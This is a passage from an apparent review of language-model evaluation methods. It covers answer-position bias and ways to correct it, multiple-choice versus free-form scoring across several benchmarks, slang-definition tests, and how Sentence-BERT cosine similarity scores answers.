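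Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 LSAT questions with the answer options in their original order and again after one shuffle. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before the shuffle and 98.7% after, and only five questions switched between right and wrong. The accuracy of a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning also barely moved, from 56.7% to 57.5%, but 308 questions switched, with 150 right only in the original order and 158 right only after the shuffle.

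Ku takes this symmetry as a sign that the small model answered erratically rather than by position. But a model that strongly preferred one letter would produce the same symmetry, because a shuffle moves the correct option onto the preferred letter about as often as off it. The letters the models chose are better evidence. None of the eight models departed significantly from an even spread, and with 1,037 answers the test would usually have detected a letter chosen 25% of the time instead of 20%. The small model was also erratic without shuffling. When asked each question five times with the options in the same order, it gave the same answer every time on only 35% of the questions.

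That result suggests that neither hard questions nor a small model is enough to cause position bias. The small model got more than 40% of the questions wrong but showed no detectable preference for a letter. Reasoning before answering may have prevented such a preference, but Ku did not test the model without reasoning.

GPT-5's stable score is weaker evidence about its preferences, because the model was seldom wrong. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) gave four models MMLU questions from five subjects, with the answer options in every possible order. Tamba could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%, and argues that a missing signal above that range means "not measurable, not unbiased".

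High accuracy also limits how much position bias can lower a score, however. On the slang test, GPT-4o chose the wrong dictionary definition on five or six of 500 items. If each letter was the correct answer for about 125 items, and all the errors were on items with the same correct letter, its accuracy would be about 4.4 points lower for that letter than for the others. Position bias can't have lowered its overall accuracy by more than 1.1 points. Llama-3-8B made 45 errors, so its accuracy could differ between letters by as much as 36 points. Wu and Sun's overall scores aren't enough to determine whether it did differ.

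High accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable score either. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared ordinary medical questions with versions biased towards option B, which was correct in one condition and wrong in the other. Accuracy changed by at most four points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87% on the ordinary questions, 80% when B was correct and 97% when B was wrong. The paper calls accuracy broadly stable, but the 17-point gap between Gemini's two biased conditions is large, and its direction suggests that Gemini avoided the option that the bias was meant to favour.

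### Correcting for the bias

Randomly shuffling the options once, as in Wu and Sun's test, keeps a model's preference for one letter from raising its expected score, but a different shuffle may give a different result. Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options once in three MMLU subjects, and five of their 11 models changed rank. Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth. The three subjects have only 300 questions in total and the models' scores were close, so chance probably contributed to these changes.

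Shuffling the options also breaks some items. An option such as "Both A and B" changes meaning when the others move, and "All of the above" makes little sense at the top of the list. Alzahrani and colleagues checked the three subjects by hand and rewrote such options before shuffling.

**All cyclic orders.** The evaluator can instead ask each question four times and rotate the options by one place each time:

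1. basalt, iron, magma, quartz
2. iron, magma, quartz, basalt
3. magma, quartz, basalt, iron
4. quartz, basalt, iron, magma

Each option now appears once at each letter, so the average accuracy no longer depends on where the correct option was originally placed. Averaging does not correct the model's individual answers, though. Rotation also keeps most neighbouring options together. For example, magma comes straight after iron in three of the four orders. If an option looks better or worse beside a particular neighbour, only the full set of 24 orders would average that out, which means running each question 24 times.

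*SCOPE* (2025) arranges the options to counter the model's measured position preferences, rather than spreading the correct answers evenly, so that the model is less likely to gain points by favouring one position.

In a majority vote, the model answers the same question with the options in several orders, and the software takes the option text chosen most often. Chauhan's system used three orders (the original, its reverse and a rotation) and kept its original answer if all three answers differed. On the 50 test questions, the vote changed four answers, all from wrong to right, which raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. On the development questions, it changed two answers, also for the better.

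Chauhan says all six corrections went in the direction that a bias towards D would predict. But on the test questions, the number of D answers fell only from 22 to 20, so at most three of the four changes can have been away from D. Chauhan also did not compare the results with asking three times in the same order, which can raise accuracy by itself. On the LSAT questions, Ku found that taking the majority of five answers, with the options in the same order each time, raised accuracy by 3.9 and 4.9 points for the two small models and by less than two points for the others.

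The choice of orders can also produce a misleading majority. If the three orders are the original, its reverse and rotation 2 in the list above, basalt comes last in two of them. A model that always answered D would then give basalt a majority based only on its position. Over the four cyclic orders, the same model would choose each option once, and the tie would show that it had no consistent answer.

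In a 2023 paper, Chujie Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, a correction that takes less computation than reordering every question. It assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is proportional to the product of a fixed preference for that letter, called the prior, and the support the option gets from its content. The evaluator estimates the prior from a small sample of questions shown in all cyclic orders, then divides it out of the model's probabilities for the remaining questions, each shown only once.

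Two options are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model sees a sample question in both orders and gives these probabilities:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text at A | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Correct text at B | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The model picks the right text both times, but it is surer when that text is at A. For each letter, multiply the two probabilities and take the square root:

A: √(0.90 × 0.20) = 0.424
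B: √(0.10 × 0.80) = 0.283

Each text appeared once at each letter, so its content affects both results equally and cancels out of their ratio. Rescaling the two results to add up to 1 gives a prior of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. With four options, the evaluator multiplies four probabilities for each letter and takes the fourth root. The evaluator then averages the priors from all the sampled questions.

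Now suppose the model sees a new question once and gives A 0.55 and B 0.45. Dividing by the prior gives

A: 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92
B: 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.13

After rescaling, these become 0.45 and 0.55, so the corrected answer is B. If the model had given A 0.90, A would still have been well ahead after the same division. PriDe therefore mainly changes answers on which the model was nearly undecided. Dividing by its prior works the same way as adding Buchanan and Foster's constant, because adding a constant to the gap between two scores also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

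For a test of 1,000 four-option items with 50 in the sample, PriDe needs 200 + 950 = 1,150 answers, while using all the cyclic orders for every item would take 4,000. But the evaluator has to assume that the preference is the same on every question, and needs the probabilities of the letters, which many companies do not provide. Even when those probabilities are available, they may be of little use if the model reasons first. A model that has just written that the answer is B will give B a probability close to 1, and dividing by 0.40 or 0.60 will not change the choice.

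Alzahrani and colleagues found that comparing the probabilities of the option letters generally gave the highest accuracy but also the strongest bias. The bias was weaker when they kept the options in the prompt but compared the probabilities of the options' full texts, and they recommend this method as a compromise. The cloze format removes the effect of order entirely, but most models score lower with it.

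Reading the letter in the model's written reply removes any apparent preference for A that comes only from replies whose first word happens to be "A", but a real preference can remain. Li and colleagues scored the letters in the models' generated text and still found the 56.9-point difference for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Where people and models put the key

People also favor certain answer positions. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel reported in 2003 that test-takers who are guessing tend to look for the answer in the middle of the list, and that question writers tend to put it there. Professional test makers largely remove the question writers' bias by spreading correct answers evenly across positions.

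Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found similar patterns in language models that write questions. They asked ten models to write four-option items on school subjects and BBC news articles, and five models that accept images to write items about pictures. On the school items, Llama models put the correct answer at A most often, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B, and Gemini models more often put it at B or C. Almost all of them put it at D too rarely.

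When Tang and colleagues told the models to leave out the letters, the models put the correct answer first even more often. So when models write questions, the letters seem to reduce a preference for the first position rather than cause it. Models may behave differently when they answer questions, but this result is a reason to doubt that removing the letters would remove position bias.

When correct answers are unevenly spread across positions, a model can score higher by favoring the same position as the test writer. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer on 20% of items and always picks C on those. These guesses add 5 percentage points to its score if the correct answers are spread evenly over four positions, and 8 points if 40% of them are at C.

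The models seem to partly determine the position of the correct option before they write any options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the correct letter from the models' internal activity as the models wrote the question. It did better than chance for every model tested. They then altered that activity in Llama-3.2-3B to move the correct option from A to B. With the best setting, the correct option moved in about 22% of the items that would otherwise have had it at A, which suggests that the activity partly determines the position.

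When asked to balance the letters, the models spread the correct answers more evenly among them. Reasoning models followed the instruction best, and DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro came close to an even spread on the news and picture items. Smaller models still did poorly. A test maker can get the same result with any model by shuffling the options with software afterwards, as long as no option refers to another by its letter.

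## The same questions asked in both formats

Even when a model isn't biased toward a particular letter and the options contain no clues, a multiple-choice test still shows it the right answer. To measure how much this helps, researchers ask the same questions with and without the options and compare the scores.

### The paired design and its trap

A model can get each question right in both formats, in neither, only with the options, or only without them. The difference between the model's two average scores is the share of questions it gets right only with the options minus the share it gets right only without them.

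A model can have a similar average in two formats but get different questions right in each. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions whose written answers software can check by rule. The model got about 52% right when it wrote the answers and about 50% when it judged each option separately. Agreement between these two formats on which problems it had solved was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between written answers and ordinary multiple choice was 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements between those two, the model chose the correct option but wrote a wrong answer.

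The main problem is that many stems work only with their options. One school science question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the keyed answer is a car engine. Without the options, "a hand warmer" is at least as good an answer, but it doesn't match the reference. Researchers have to remove such questions, or they will count good answers as errors.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, removed questions whose stems mention the options ("Which of the following") or are unfinished sentences. This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. They then dropped questions whose answers their marking software could not handle, such as those that ask for a ruling and the reason for it. Chandak and colleagues had two people check whether each question was specific enough and had only one correct answer. That left 493 questions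 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The remaining questions were skewed towards science and mathematics, where unique answers are more common.

A measured gap between the two formats therefore applies to questions with one short, definite answer, and may not hold for the questions that were left out. Questions about word meaning are less likely than most to be filtered out, since they usually have one intended answer.

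Starting with open questions and adding options avoids stems that make sense only with their options. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) did this and reports that accuracy rose greatly when options were added. Raman and colleagues included several benchmarks of this kind, with distractors taken mostly from wrong answers given by 60 open models.

### Reasoning before or after the options appear

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They wanted to know whether options help more when the model can reason about them, so they varied what it saw and when:

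- The model sees only the options, reasons and picks one.
- It sees only the question, reasons and writes an answer.
- It sees the question and the options together, reasons and picks one.
- It sees only the question and reasons. It then sees the options and must reply at once with a letter.

In the two-stage version, a model would read "Safe, my bruddah", work out what the word means, and only then see the four definitions.

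Another variation included a "none of the above" option, worded "No other option is correct" because the options were in random order. When there were four options, this one replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a random wrong answer in the rest.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they never saw them. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, which always write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.34% without options and could gain at most 22.7 points.

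Some of the gain is luck. Raman and colleagues allowed for this by asking what a model would score if it chose correctly whenever it could write the answer and guessed blindly otherwise. For n options,

excess = multiple-choice accuracy − [free-form accuracy × (1 − 1/n) + 1/n]

A model that writes the right answer to 60% of four-option questions should score 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.25, or 70%, when it sees the options and guesses at random on the rest. If it scores 90%, the excess is 20 points. Nearly every model had a positive excess.

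Raman and colleagues call this excess "exploitation", but the formula doesn't distinguish test-taking tricks from partial knowledge. In the earlier example, the test-taker's idea of each slang word fits the right definition and 67 others. That test-taker would have an excess of 73 points, all from real but vague knowledge. Strict marking may also have widened the gap, because the software compared numbers and formulas rather than meanings, and it rejected answers with unnecessary digits if those digits were wrong.

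A reasoning model got some questions right with the options and wrong without them. Working out a wrong answer and then picking the option closest to it accounted for only about 23% of these cases.

The two-stage version gives better evidence that the options themselves help. Raman and colleagues gave a model credit if either its written answer or the letter it picked afterwards was right. They then subtracted what it could score from the options alone, and chance from the two-stage score. On this measure, all but one of the models they could test did better when they reasoned with the options in view. Most reasoning models could not be tested this way, because they start reasoning again as soon as they see the options. The Qwen3 models' reasoning can be switched off for the second stage, so they could be included, and they gained more than any of the ordinary models.

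Reconsidering their answers was less useful to reasoning models when the options included "none of the above", and most lost 2 to 15 points of accuracy. DeepSeek R1 (70B) chose this option on 58% of the questions where it was correct and picked a wrong answer on the other 42%. It chose the option on only 6% of the remaining questions, so it wasn't simply choosing the new option indiscriminately.

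Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good guide to free-form performance if the model reasons only before it sees the options. This is plausible, since by then the model has usually reached an answer and the letter mostly records it. Wu and Sun's slang prompt, by contrast, showed the definitions straight away but required a single letter with no explanation, so GPT-4o could not eliminate options in writing. That rules out written elimination as a source of the gap between its two slang scores, but the gap could still come partly from how easy it is to reject three unrelated definitions.

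### What a wrong choice says about the mistake

The summary of the 2026 version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds that a model's wrong choice often misrepresents its real mistake, but gives no figure for this. It can happen because a model whose own answer is missing from the list still has to pick an option. If its own answer for an idiom was "to get angry", and the wrong options were "to give up a habit" and "to fill a pail", its choice would reveal little about the misunderstanding. Distractors with defined roles, such as those in the MIDI idiom benchmark, are informative only if they cover the mistakes that models make. Asking for a free-form answer first would show whether they do.

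Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, saw similar behaviour in models' replies to 670 atmospheric science problems with four options each. The models answered them both by picking a letter and, without seeing the options, by writing a short program to compute the answer. When a model's program was far off, its multiple-choice reply often reached the same wrong value and then picked the nearest option. Some replies stated that the computed value was not on the list. If the nearest option was the correct answer, the reply was scored as correct despite the wrong calculation.

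The table gives their results in percent. A computed answer counts as right if it is within 20% of the reference, which allows for most rounding errors.

| Model | Chose an option | Corrected for guessing | Computed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 94.5 | 92.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 88.5 | 84.7 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 53.0 |
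| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3 | 51.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0 | 42.7 | 21.9 |

Faulty answer keys explain part of the gap, because a wrong key lowers the score of a model that computes the right value more than that of a model that picks the closest option. The 670 problems come from 67 templates, and Ran and colleagues found defects in 19 of the templates. Without those 19, the gap after correction was still 12 to 27 points. The gap may also overstate the effect of the options for the weakest models, because writing a working program is a separate skill. On another set of problems, the stronger models did about equally well with and without programs.

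### When the ranking holds and when it changes

A large gap would matter less if the models kept the same ranking in both formats. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found one such case in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, which tested six chatbots with web search on questions about the day's BBC news in six languages. Most of the study used five-option questions, but for one day, April 6, 2026, it used both formats. Five chatbots answered 150 questions each and Gemini 3 Pro answered 100, for 850 pairs of answers.

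The six chatbots were right 86.9% of the time with the options and 70.2% to 71.1% of the time without them, depending on which of three model graders marked the answers. The gap was 22 points for GPT-4o mini, 13 for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro, but the six ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever grader was used.

Blind guessing explains less than half of this gap. Chatbots that could write about 70% to 71% of the answers should have scored 76% to 77% with five options, by Raman and colleagues' formula. The rest could come from ruling out options, or from written answers that were close but not specific enough. The distractors, which included near-miss numbers and statements attributed to the wrong person, were supposed to prevent elimination. But when Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, chatbots scored 51% to 61% on questions drawn from news published after their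 training, compared with 20% for chance. Some questions covered older background facts, so memory contributed too.

Chandak and colleagues got a different result when they compared 17 models. On their filtered GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points without the options, and the best model scored only 60%. The models' ranking also changed without the options. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all commercial models tuned for chat, rose. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B, whose weights are public, fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM and Llama-4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond.

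Seventeen models form 136 pairs that could change places, while six form only 15. The six chatbots were also far apart, with scores from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main news study, so most could keep their order even if some lost more points than others. Chance can also reorder models with close scores, because a score near 50% on 126 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points. But Chandak and colleagues marked some of the changes as statistically significant, so chance is not the whole explanation.

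The two studies also measured different abilities. More than 70% of the chatbots' errors in the main news study came from failing to find the right source. A chatbot that searches badly will do worse in either format, so the ranking should stay stable. GPQA-Diamond questions depend more on whether a model can work out an answer by itself, and models may differ in how well they can instead find the answer by comparing the options.

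The most likely explanation may be how the models were trained. Suzgun and colleagues tested only commercial chatbots, all built to answer people's questions in words. Chandak and colleagues compared such models with open ones, and much of the change in ranking they describe was between these two groups. If developers tuned some of the open models more closely to multiple-choice benchmarks, those models' scores would fall more without the options. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, training on multiple-choice questions raised scores in that format but made models worse at open questions, which is some evidence that training can have this effect. Nobody has tested whether it explains the changes in Chandak and colleagues' rankings.

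Ran and colleagues' table also contains one reversal between formats. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 by 8.0 points when choosing an answer and lost by 7.2 when computing one. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the problems come from only 67 templates, but the format can evidently change which of two strong models looks better.

### The wording of the options

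The comparison is more complicated when the evaluator scores options by the probability the model assigns to their text, because a model may have learned an answer but assign a low probability to its wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to isolate this effect. They trained one on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, with matched settings, so both should have learned much the same facts. The table shows the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with each model answering in its own language.

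| Scoring method | English model | Spanish model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's text | 71.6 | 66.3 | 5.3 |
| Adjusted for number of characters | 66.6 | 60.7 | 5.9 |
| Adjusted for number of tokens | 65.7 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| Adjusted for how common the option is by itself | 61.2 | 56.9 | 4.4 |
| Written answer, exact match | 33.1 | 33.2 | −0.1 |

The usual length corrections widened the gap. It disappeared when the models wrote their own answers, but both models then scored very low, possibly because exact matching missed many correct answers.

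Janeiro and colleagues then had a language model paraphrase the options. When they replaced only the key with its most probable paraphrase, accuracy rose by about 8 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and about 14 for larger ones. When they did this only to the distractors, accuracy fell by about 12 or 13 points. Part of both changes is automatic, because the best of several wordings can never score lower than the original. Still, the size of the changes shows how much accuracy depends on an arbitrary choice of words. For example, the models scored "Streak test" higher than "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile".

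Their proposed method, ParaEval, gives every option the same advantage. It scores the original wording and up to five paraphrases, and keeps the highest:

option's score = the largest log P(wording | question) among its wordings

The model's answer is the option with the highest score. With worked examples in each model's own language, switching from standard scoring to ParaEval reduced the English–Spanish gap from 2.3 points to 0.3 on ARC-Easy and from 2.7 to 0.5 on MMLU. Janeiro and colleagues also trained a model on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back, which changes the wording but should keep the facts. On ARC-Easy, this model trailed the ordinary English model by 2.3 points under standard scoring and by 0.1 under ParaEval.

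The argument assumes that the translations preserved the facts. If some were lost, part of the original gap was real, and removing it completely would hide a true difference. Three model graders rated a sample of the translations highly, which makes large losses unlikely. On HellaSwag, ParaEval raised the score of the model trained on back-translated English, but the ordinary English and Spanish models scored lower with it, probably because some wrong endings had been awkwardly worded and therefore easy to reject.

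Wu and Sun scored the letter the model chose, so their slang test did not use this kind of scoring. But their free-form task has a related weakness because it compares each definition with a single reference. Janeiro and colleagues found that accepting more answers also narrowed gaps in written tests. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap between the smallest English and Spanish models fell from 2.2 points to almost zero after the researchers added references and used examples in each model's language.

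### Defining new words and doing other things with them

The closest evidence to Wu and Sun's slang test comes from Chinese. *CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,759 new words and expressions, mostly internet slang, and tested 18 models on them. Each model first defined every expression without seeing it in context, and another model judged whether the definition was correct. The tested model then did a second task that depended on the type of expression. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, defined 67.7% of the expressions correctly, while native speakers defined 85.6% of a sample correctly. Kimi-K2.5 scored 81.9% on the second tasks.

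Most of the second tasks were multiple-choice. The table compares two of them with the definitions, in percent.

| Type of expression | Model | Defined correctly | Chose correctly | Choice corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases and memes | Kimi-K2.5 | 67.6 | 75.4 | 67.2 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 52.7 | 68.8 | 58.4 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 16.7 | 29.6 | 6.1 |
| Old words with new senses | Kimi-K2.5 | 67.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
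| | GPT-5.1 | 54.9 | 96.5 | 95.3 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 19.3 | 91.0 | 88.1 |

For stock phrases, the model read a description of a situation and picked the phrase that suited it. The distractors were drawn at random from the phrases in other items, as in Wu and Sun's test. After correcting for guessing, Kimi-K2.5 did no better than its definitions would predict, so random distractors are evidently not always easy to rule out. Memes about human foibles can suit many situations, and one printed item has two defensible answers. In it, a 62-year-old gets carried away building a giant snow monster. The intended answer is a phrase meaning that men never really grow up, but one distractor is a line of poetry about an old man acting with youthful wildness.

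For old words with new senses, the model was given four sentences containing the same word and had to pick the one that used its new meaning. The Chinese for "raising fish", for example, can now mean keeping several romantic prospects at once. Three of the sentences were about fish and one was about flirting. Anyone who knows only the ordinary meaning can find the odd one out, so the high score is weak evidence that a model knows the new senses. This would explain how Gemma 3 4B chose correctly 91.0% of the time but defined only 19.3% of the words.

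For three types of expression that disguise an ordinary phrase, the second task was to write out the original phrase. For instance, the number 886 sounds like "bye-bye" when read aloud in Mandarin. Zhao and colleagues counted how often a model failed to restore the original phrase after defining the expression correctly. For Chinese characters swapped for similar-sounding ones, the failure rate among five models ranged from 24.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 54.1% for Gemma 3 27B. Kimi-K2.5 failed on 27.9%.

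Many of the failures were paraphrases. Given "3q", which stands for the English "thank you", Kimi-K2.5 explained the sound correctly but gave the original phrase as the Chinese word for thanks. The software accepted only exact matches, so it marked the answer wrong. A model can therefore know what an expression means without reliably producing the exact words it stands for. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the model could use the expression in conversation.

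The gap between the definition task and the second tasks isn't purely an effect of format, because most of the second tasks also included a sentence or a situation, while the definition task gave only the expression. Zhao and colleagues took the 1,058 expressions that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define and added a sentence that used each one. The three models then defined 37% to 50% of them correctly. A language model that had seen the reference definitions wrote those sentences, so some may have revealed the meaning. Wu and Sun's definition task always included an example sentence, which may make it easier than Zhao and colleagues' version.

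### Recognising, recalling, stating and using a meaning

These results are easier to reconcile if knowing a word involves several abilities. A model recognises the meaning of "bruddah" if it can pick "alternate spelling of brother" from a list. It recalls the meaning if it can produce the idea of a brother or close friend without a list. A free-form answer must also state that idea precisely enough for a reader or grader to accept it. Using the word requires further knowledge, such as that it suits a friend better than a judge.

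A right answer in multiple choice is evidence that the model can recognize the word's meaning, but only precisely enough to rule out the wrong options. An acceptable definition is evidence that it can both recall the meaning and state it, unless the example sentence gave the meaning away. A rejected definition is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned the word, may have learned it but described it badly, or may have given a good definition that the grader wrongly rejected.

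Tests of whether a model can use a word are rarer. In Wu and Sun's Task 1, the model filled a gap with a slang word, but it chose the word from four options. A more direct test would have the model write its own sentences with the word and ask speakers whether the sentences sound right. It would also help to include situations where the word would be out of place, since a model could otherwise copy a familiar sentence pattern.

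Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, chose each question's format to match the knowledge they wanted to test. Their questions cover facts about Kiswahili and English that matter for teaching children to read. Multiple-choice items test whether a model can tell a correct form from plausible mistakes, such as whether "dh" in "fedha" stands for one sound or two. Short-answer items test whether it can produce a form unaided, such as "ukanusho", the Kiswahili term for the negated form of a verb. Because the two formats cover different facts, comparing their scores can't show how much the options help a model. Lelièvre and colleagues also warn that a model could pass the benchmark and still fail to apply what it knows. They are developing separate tests in which models assess and write texts for beginning readers.

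The short-answer items show how hard it is to list every acceptable answer, even for simple facts. The graders accepted only answers that matched a listed one, ignoring differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing. During development, many models gave the same valid synonym for some items, but the list didn't include it. A native speaker who reviewed the Kiswahili items mostly added more correct answers.

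### The cases for and against multiple choice

The best reason to use multiple choice is that everyone can agree on the score. Software compares a letter with the key, so the score doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, and anyone can check it later. Scoring also takes little computation when it uses only the probabilities of the options. This makes it practical to test a model repeatedly during training, when its written answers may still be poor. Multiple choice saves less computation with models that reason before answering. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer replies with options than without, because they often solved the question first and then went through the list. Testing 17 models in free form cost no more than testing them with multiple choice, even including the model grader.

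Answer options also set the level of detail. The question "What does 'bruddah' mean?" could be answered with a note on spelling, a synonym or an account of who says it to whom. Four definitions show which kind of answer the dictionary gives, so the model doesn't lose points for giving another kind.

In 2003, Michael Rodriguez combined 56 correlations from 29 studies of people that compared multiple-choice with written answers. When the two formats used the same stems, the average correlation, corrected for measurement error, was close to 1, so people who did well in one format also did well in the other, though the written version may have been harder. Correlations were lower when the stems differed, especially for essays. The six chatbots in the news study showed the same pattern as Rodriguez's test-takers. But developers can train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions and very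 few written ones, so a model may be more likely than a person to do well in one format but not the other. Chandak and colleagues' rankings suggest that this sometimes happens.

One argument against multiple-choice tests is that they differ from how people use language models. Raman and colleagues cite a study of real conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions. Someone who asks what a slang word means doesn't give the model four definitions to choose from. A model that can only recognise the right definition in a list may give that person a wrong answer.

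An evaluator also cannot convert a multiple-choice score into a free-form one by subtracting a fixed amount. The gap ranged from 11 to 22 points across six chatbots on one day's news and was often larger in other studies. Multiple-choice scores can hide differences between good models. Nearly all the reasoning models that Raman and colleagues tested scored above 90% when given the options, and the differences between larger and smaller models appeared mainly in their free-form answers.

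Balepur and colleagues favour formats in which models write and explain their answers, but they would keep multiple choice and fix its flaws. That seems reasonable for questions about meaning. Multiple choice can show whether a model can tell a word's meaning from specific alternatives, and it may be good enough for ranking models with similar training. But written answers are needed to show that a model can explain slang.

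Wu and Sun collected both multiple-choice and free-form answers, but we can't tell from their averages whether GPT-4o could also explain the words whose definitions it picked correctly.

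## How embedding similarity scores an answer, and tests on controlled sentence pairs

The meaning of Wu and Sun's similarity scores depends on how a Sentence-BERT network turns text into numbers and what its developers trained it to do.

### From two texts to one number

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, built the first SBERT networks from Google's BERT. An SBERT network scores a pair of texts in four steps.

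1. Software splits each text into tokens.
2. The network gives every token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "crazy" gets one vector in "crazy about jazz" and another in "a crazy driver".
3. The network combines the token vectors into a single vector, a step called pooling. Reimers and Gurevych tried three ways of doing this and made the plain average their default. The result is the text's embedding, and it has the same length whether the text has one word or fifty.
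4. Software computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

For embeddings u and v, the formula is

cosine similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … ) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths means that only the directions of the embeddings matter. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

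Here is a toy calculation with two numbers per vector. Suppose the first number stands for madness and the second for the tone in which people use a word. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few have such a neat meaning. The Online Slang Dictionary defines "cuckoo" as "crazy", which gets the vector (1, 0). A model answers "crazy, jokingly". If "crazy" again gets (1, 0) and "jokingly" gets (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and

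cosine similarity = (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) / (1 × √(0.5² + 0.5²)) = 0.5 / 0.707 = 0.71

The answer contains the whole of the dictionary's definition, but it scores 0.71 instead of 1 because it adds a remark about tone.

Averaging word vectors can also hide a word that matters. Suppose two eleven-word sentences differ in one word. The ten shared words each have the vector (1, 0), while the eleventh has (0, 1) in one sentence and the opposite vector, (0, −1), in the other. The averages are (10/11, 1/11) and (10/11, −1/11), and their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. In a real network, the changed word also alters the vectors of the words around it, so the score can fall further than in this example, by an amount that depends on the network's training.

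### What the training rewards

Reimers and Gurevych trained their main networks on about a million sentence pairs. People had labelled each pair as an entailment (the first sentence implies the second), a contradiction or neither. During training, two copies of the network with identical weights embed the two sentences, and a small classifier predicts the label from both embeddings and the differences between them:

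label probabilities = softmax(W × (u, v, |u − v|))

Here |u − v| is the list of absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings, and W is a table of weights that the classifier learns. Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the network and the classifier together to make the correct labels more probable.

This training includes contradictions, but it may not place opposites far apart. The classifier can learn to give great weight to a few numbers in the embeddings that indicate a contradiction. Scoring drops the classifier and uses cosine similarity, which has no such weights, so the embeddings could encode a contradiction without lowering the cosine much.

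Other training methods define similarity differently. In one experiment, Reimers and Gurevych trained a network on sets of three sentences from the same Wikipedia article, so that two sentences from the same section would have closer embeddings than two from different sections. In the article on the broadcaster Alice Arnold, a sentence about joining the BBC Radio Drama Company in 1988 counted as a match for one about gaining media attention in 2012. The training rewarded similar embeddings for these two sentences even though they report different facts.

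Wu and Sun removed duplicate slang with an SBERT network called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and may have used it for the free-form task too. According to the *Pretrained Models* page of Sentence Transformers, the library that distributes these networks, the "all-" family is meant for general use and was trained on more than a billion pairs. According to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, the network was trained to take one sentence of a pair and identify the other among randomly sampled sentences.

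This training task is a multiple-choice test with randomly chosen wrong options, and it has the same weakness as the slang test. Matching the rough topic is usually enough to pick the right sentence. A randomly sampled sentence is seldom the opposite of the right one, so the training does little to make the network separate sentences with opposite meanings.

Embedding similarity works well for comparing topics. In an example from Sentence Transformers, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gives "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" a similarity of 0.67, while each scores 0.14 or less with "He drove to the stadium".

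A much smaller difference can decide whether an answer is correct, and which difference matters depends on the question. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied sentence pairs that people had compared on one named aspect. When that aspect was whether two dishes contained meat, GPT-3.5 summarised the descriptions as "No meat" and "Meat included". Tu and colleagues use this pair to show that answers with opposite meanings can have very similar embeddings. Both phrases are about meat, and the encoder (the network that produces the embeddings) received only the phrases, without the question that made them opposites. Wu and Sun's score likewise compares two definitions without the slang word or its example sentence.

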